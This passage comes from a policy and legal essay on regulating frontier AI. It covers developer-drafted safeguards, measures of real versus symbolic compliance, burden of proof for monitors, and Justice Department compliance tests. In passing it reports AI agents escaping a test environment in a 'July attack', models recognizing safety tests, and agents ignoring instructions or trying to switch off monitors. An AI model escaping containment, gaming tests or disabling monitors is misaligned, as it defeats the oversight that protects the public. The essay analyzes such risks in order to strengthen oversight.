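Developers' influence, which the argument has so far treated as a danger, may also be the best way to arrive at good law. Developers' engineers know how a model misbehaved in training, which monitors raise too many false alarms, and what agents try when a test goes wrong. Hatheway observes, as a criticism of the industry, that most of the qualified researchers work there. But this also means that outsiders who wrote detailed rules today would lack most of the field's expertise.

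Rules written too early can also entrench mistakes. If a legislature had required a fixed set of safety tests in 2024, a pass would have meant less each year as models learned to recognize tests, but developers could still have cited it in court. In a passage from that year that the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic similarly said that nobody yet knew which standards would be appropriate, and that the way to learn was to build a prototype and gather evidence. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

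A standard based on practice can improve without new legislation. If courts ask what careful developers do, each improvement at one company raises the legal standard for the others. OpenAI's leaders have compared building AI safeguards to making driving safer through better roads and the enforcement of seat belt laws, according to the L.A. Times. The history of the seat belt gives them some support. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the design, long before most governments required belts. But some car makers might have left belts out if federal rules had not required them in new American cars from 1968.

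Industry practice can get worse as easily as it improves. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping its promise to pause. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early design choices can shape policy for a long time. They mainly have policymakers in mind, but a weak threshold that five companies copied from one another could be as hard to change as one in a statute.

Anthropic's position has changed since 2024. By June 2026, Amodei wanted mandatory third-party testing of the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A large company may welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, but his proposal still suggests that at least one leading developer thinks the industry has learned enough for lawmakers to act.

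There is a strong argument for having developers draft the first version of a test or safeguard. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who supply much of this argument, pair developer drafting with government verification. The argument gives judges no reason to accept a developer's version without checking whether it works.

### Telling better practice from symbolic compliance

Longer frameworks do not show whether practice is improving. The following measures would help separate real improvement from structures that mainly signal compliance.

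| Measure | Sign of improving practice | Sign of symbolic compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Time that outside testers need to defeat the safeguards | Rises with each new model | Stays flat while the documents grow |
| Who discovers that agents have escaped | Usually the developer, within minutes | Often the victim, days later |
| What happens at a capability threshold | The developer delays or restricts some releases | Models rarely reach it, or the developer redefines it |
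| How developers amend their frameworks | They add promises that outsiders can check | They replace specific promises with words like "appropriate" |

Each measure can mislead on its own. Testing times are comparable only if testers have similar skill and access each time. A count of incidents would be worse, because a developer that watches its agents more closely will find more incidents. OpenAI's 80 reported losses of control could reflect poor containment, unusually careful counting, or both. The share of incidents that the developer discovers first is harder to inflate.

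The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra suggest that developers' practices are improving, but developers' looser compliance documents and OpenAI's slow discovery of the July attack suggest the opposite.

Outsiders will struggle to collect better data because developers' incident reports and their assessments of risk from internal use are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymized annual summaries of the incidents. If those summaries included how developers learned of each incident and how long that took, researchers could begin to compare one year with the next without seeing any company's secrets.

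### Who has to prove that a safeguard works

When the evidence about a safeguard is poor, the result of a case depends on which side has the burden of proof. Suppose a monitor catches somewhere between 40% and 95% of dangerous actions, and nobody can narrow the range. A plaintiff who must prove that the monitor was inadequate will probably lose. But if the developer must prove that it was adequate, the developer will probably lose, and will have a strong reason to measure its monitor before the next case.

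American drug law puts this burden on manufacturers. Since 1962, they have had to show through well-controlled studies that a new drug is effective before they sell it. British workplace safety law has a milder rule that requires no advance approval. An employer prosecuted for failing to protect people as far as was reasonably practicable must prove that it could not practicably have done more.

The British rule would suit frontier AI better than drug-style trials, which take years, because developers release models every few months. Once a plaintiff had shown that a safeguard failed and harm followed, the developer would have to show that the safeguard had performed well in realistic tests and that no affordable improvement was available. A framework alone could not meet that burden, so the fourth step of the argument would fail.

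No developer can prove that a model is safe in general. If a safeguard withstands *n* independent attempts to defeat it, the tester can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*. At that confidence, showing that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts would succeed takes about 300 attempts without a failure, and showing fewer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The agents in the July attack allegedly took about 17,600 actions, so such a group could find a weakness too rare for an ordinary test to reveal. The formula also understates the risk because attackers adapt to what they learn.

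The burden should therefore apply to specific claims, such as a claim that a monitor reports every attempt to switch it off. Meeting it would still be expensive, so a legislature could limit it to the large developers that SB 53 already defines by revenue. A start-up would then not need to run thousands of tests before defending itself.

A simpler reform would bar judges from presuming that a safeguard is adequate because a developer adopted it. A statute could count a framework, a committee's approval or a completed audit in the developer's favor only if the developer also produces results showing how the safeguard performed. The July version of SB 813 was closer to this approach because its advanced standards would have required "demonstrable outcomes". The signed law omits those standards.

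The employment research suggests that a prohibition alone would not be enough, because many judges seem to have drawn forbidden inferences from employers' policies without noticing. A requirement that judges write down what evidence showed that the safeguard worked would be harder to overlook, and an appeals court could check the answer. *Political Economy and Working Law* warns that such a reform might be difficult to pass.

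### The Justice Department's compliance test

Federal prosecutors already ask other companies for evidence of this sort. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists three questions for prosecutors investigating a company: whether its compliance program is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. The 2020 edition explains that prosecutors consider the program's effectiveness both at the time of the offense and when they decide whether to bring charges, so a company cannot rely only on repairs made after the offense.

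In a case like the July attack, prosecutors could ask how OpenAI had designed the test environment, whether the people watching the test had authority to stop it, and whether anyone noticed the escape. A safety committee's approval would help answer only the first question.

Some evidence suggests that this approach is demanding. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of nearly 5,000 organizations sentenced since 1992 had received credit for an effective compliance program. These organizations were not a fair sample, because companies with convincing programs often avoid prosecution. But the figure shows that a company does not earn credit at sentencing just by having a compliance manual.

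On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for judging compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use "SI", its abbreviation for super intelligence. Prosecutors have had no time to build a record of applying it to AI developers. The administration has largely favored voluntary, industry-led safeguards, as Tam notes, so prosecutors might apply the guidance leniently.

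The model has other limits. Prosecutors ask these questions only when they suspect a crime, and a developer can release a dangerous model without committing one. Hacking offenses generally require intent, which would be hard to prove against a company whose agents had ignored their instructions. The department also decides largely in private. Winston & Strawn's *DOJ Launches New Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) warns that whether a company qualifies for leniency remains within the department's discretion. Victims usually cannot appeal a decision not to prosecute, and other companies may never learn the reasons for it.

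Professionals can also replace the question of whether a compliance program works with a list of features it should have. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026), a company seeking leniency must find the root cause of its misconduct, have an effective compliance program, and earn credit for cooperation, which prosecutors do not presume. The article advises companies to ensure their programs reflect the department's criteria, including adequate resources, independence and regular testing. This advice is sensible, but a company could follow all of it and learn little about whether its program prevents misconduct.

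State officials could ask the department's third question without waiting for a crime. New York's new office has express authority to add reporting requirements, so it could ask developers to publish how each safeguard performed in tests and in use. An Illinois auditor could report what happened when someone tried to defeat the safeguards. A judge in a later case could read those results alongside the framework.
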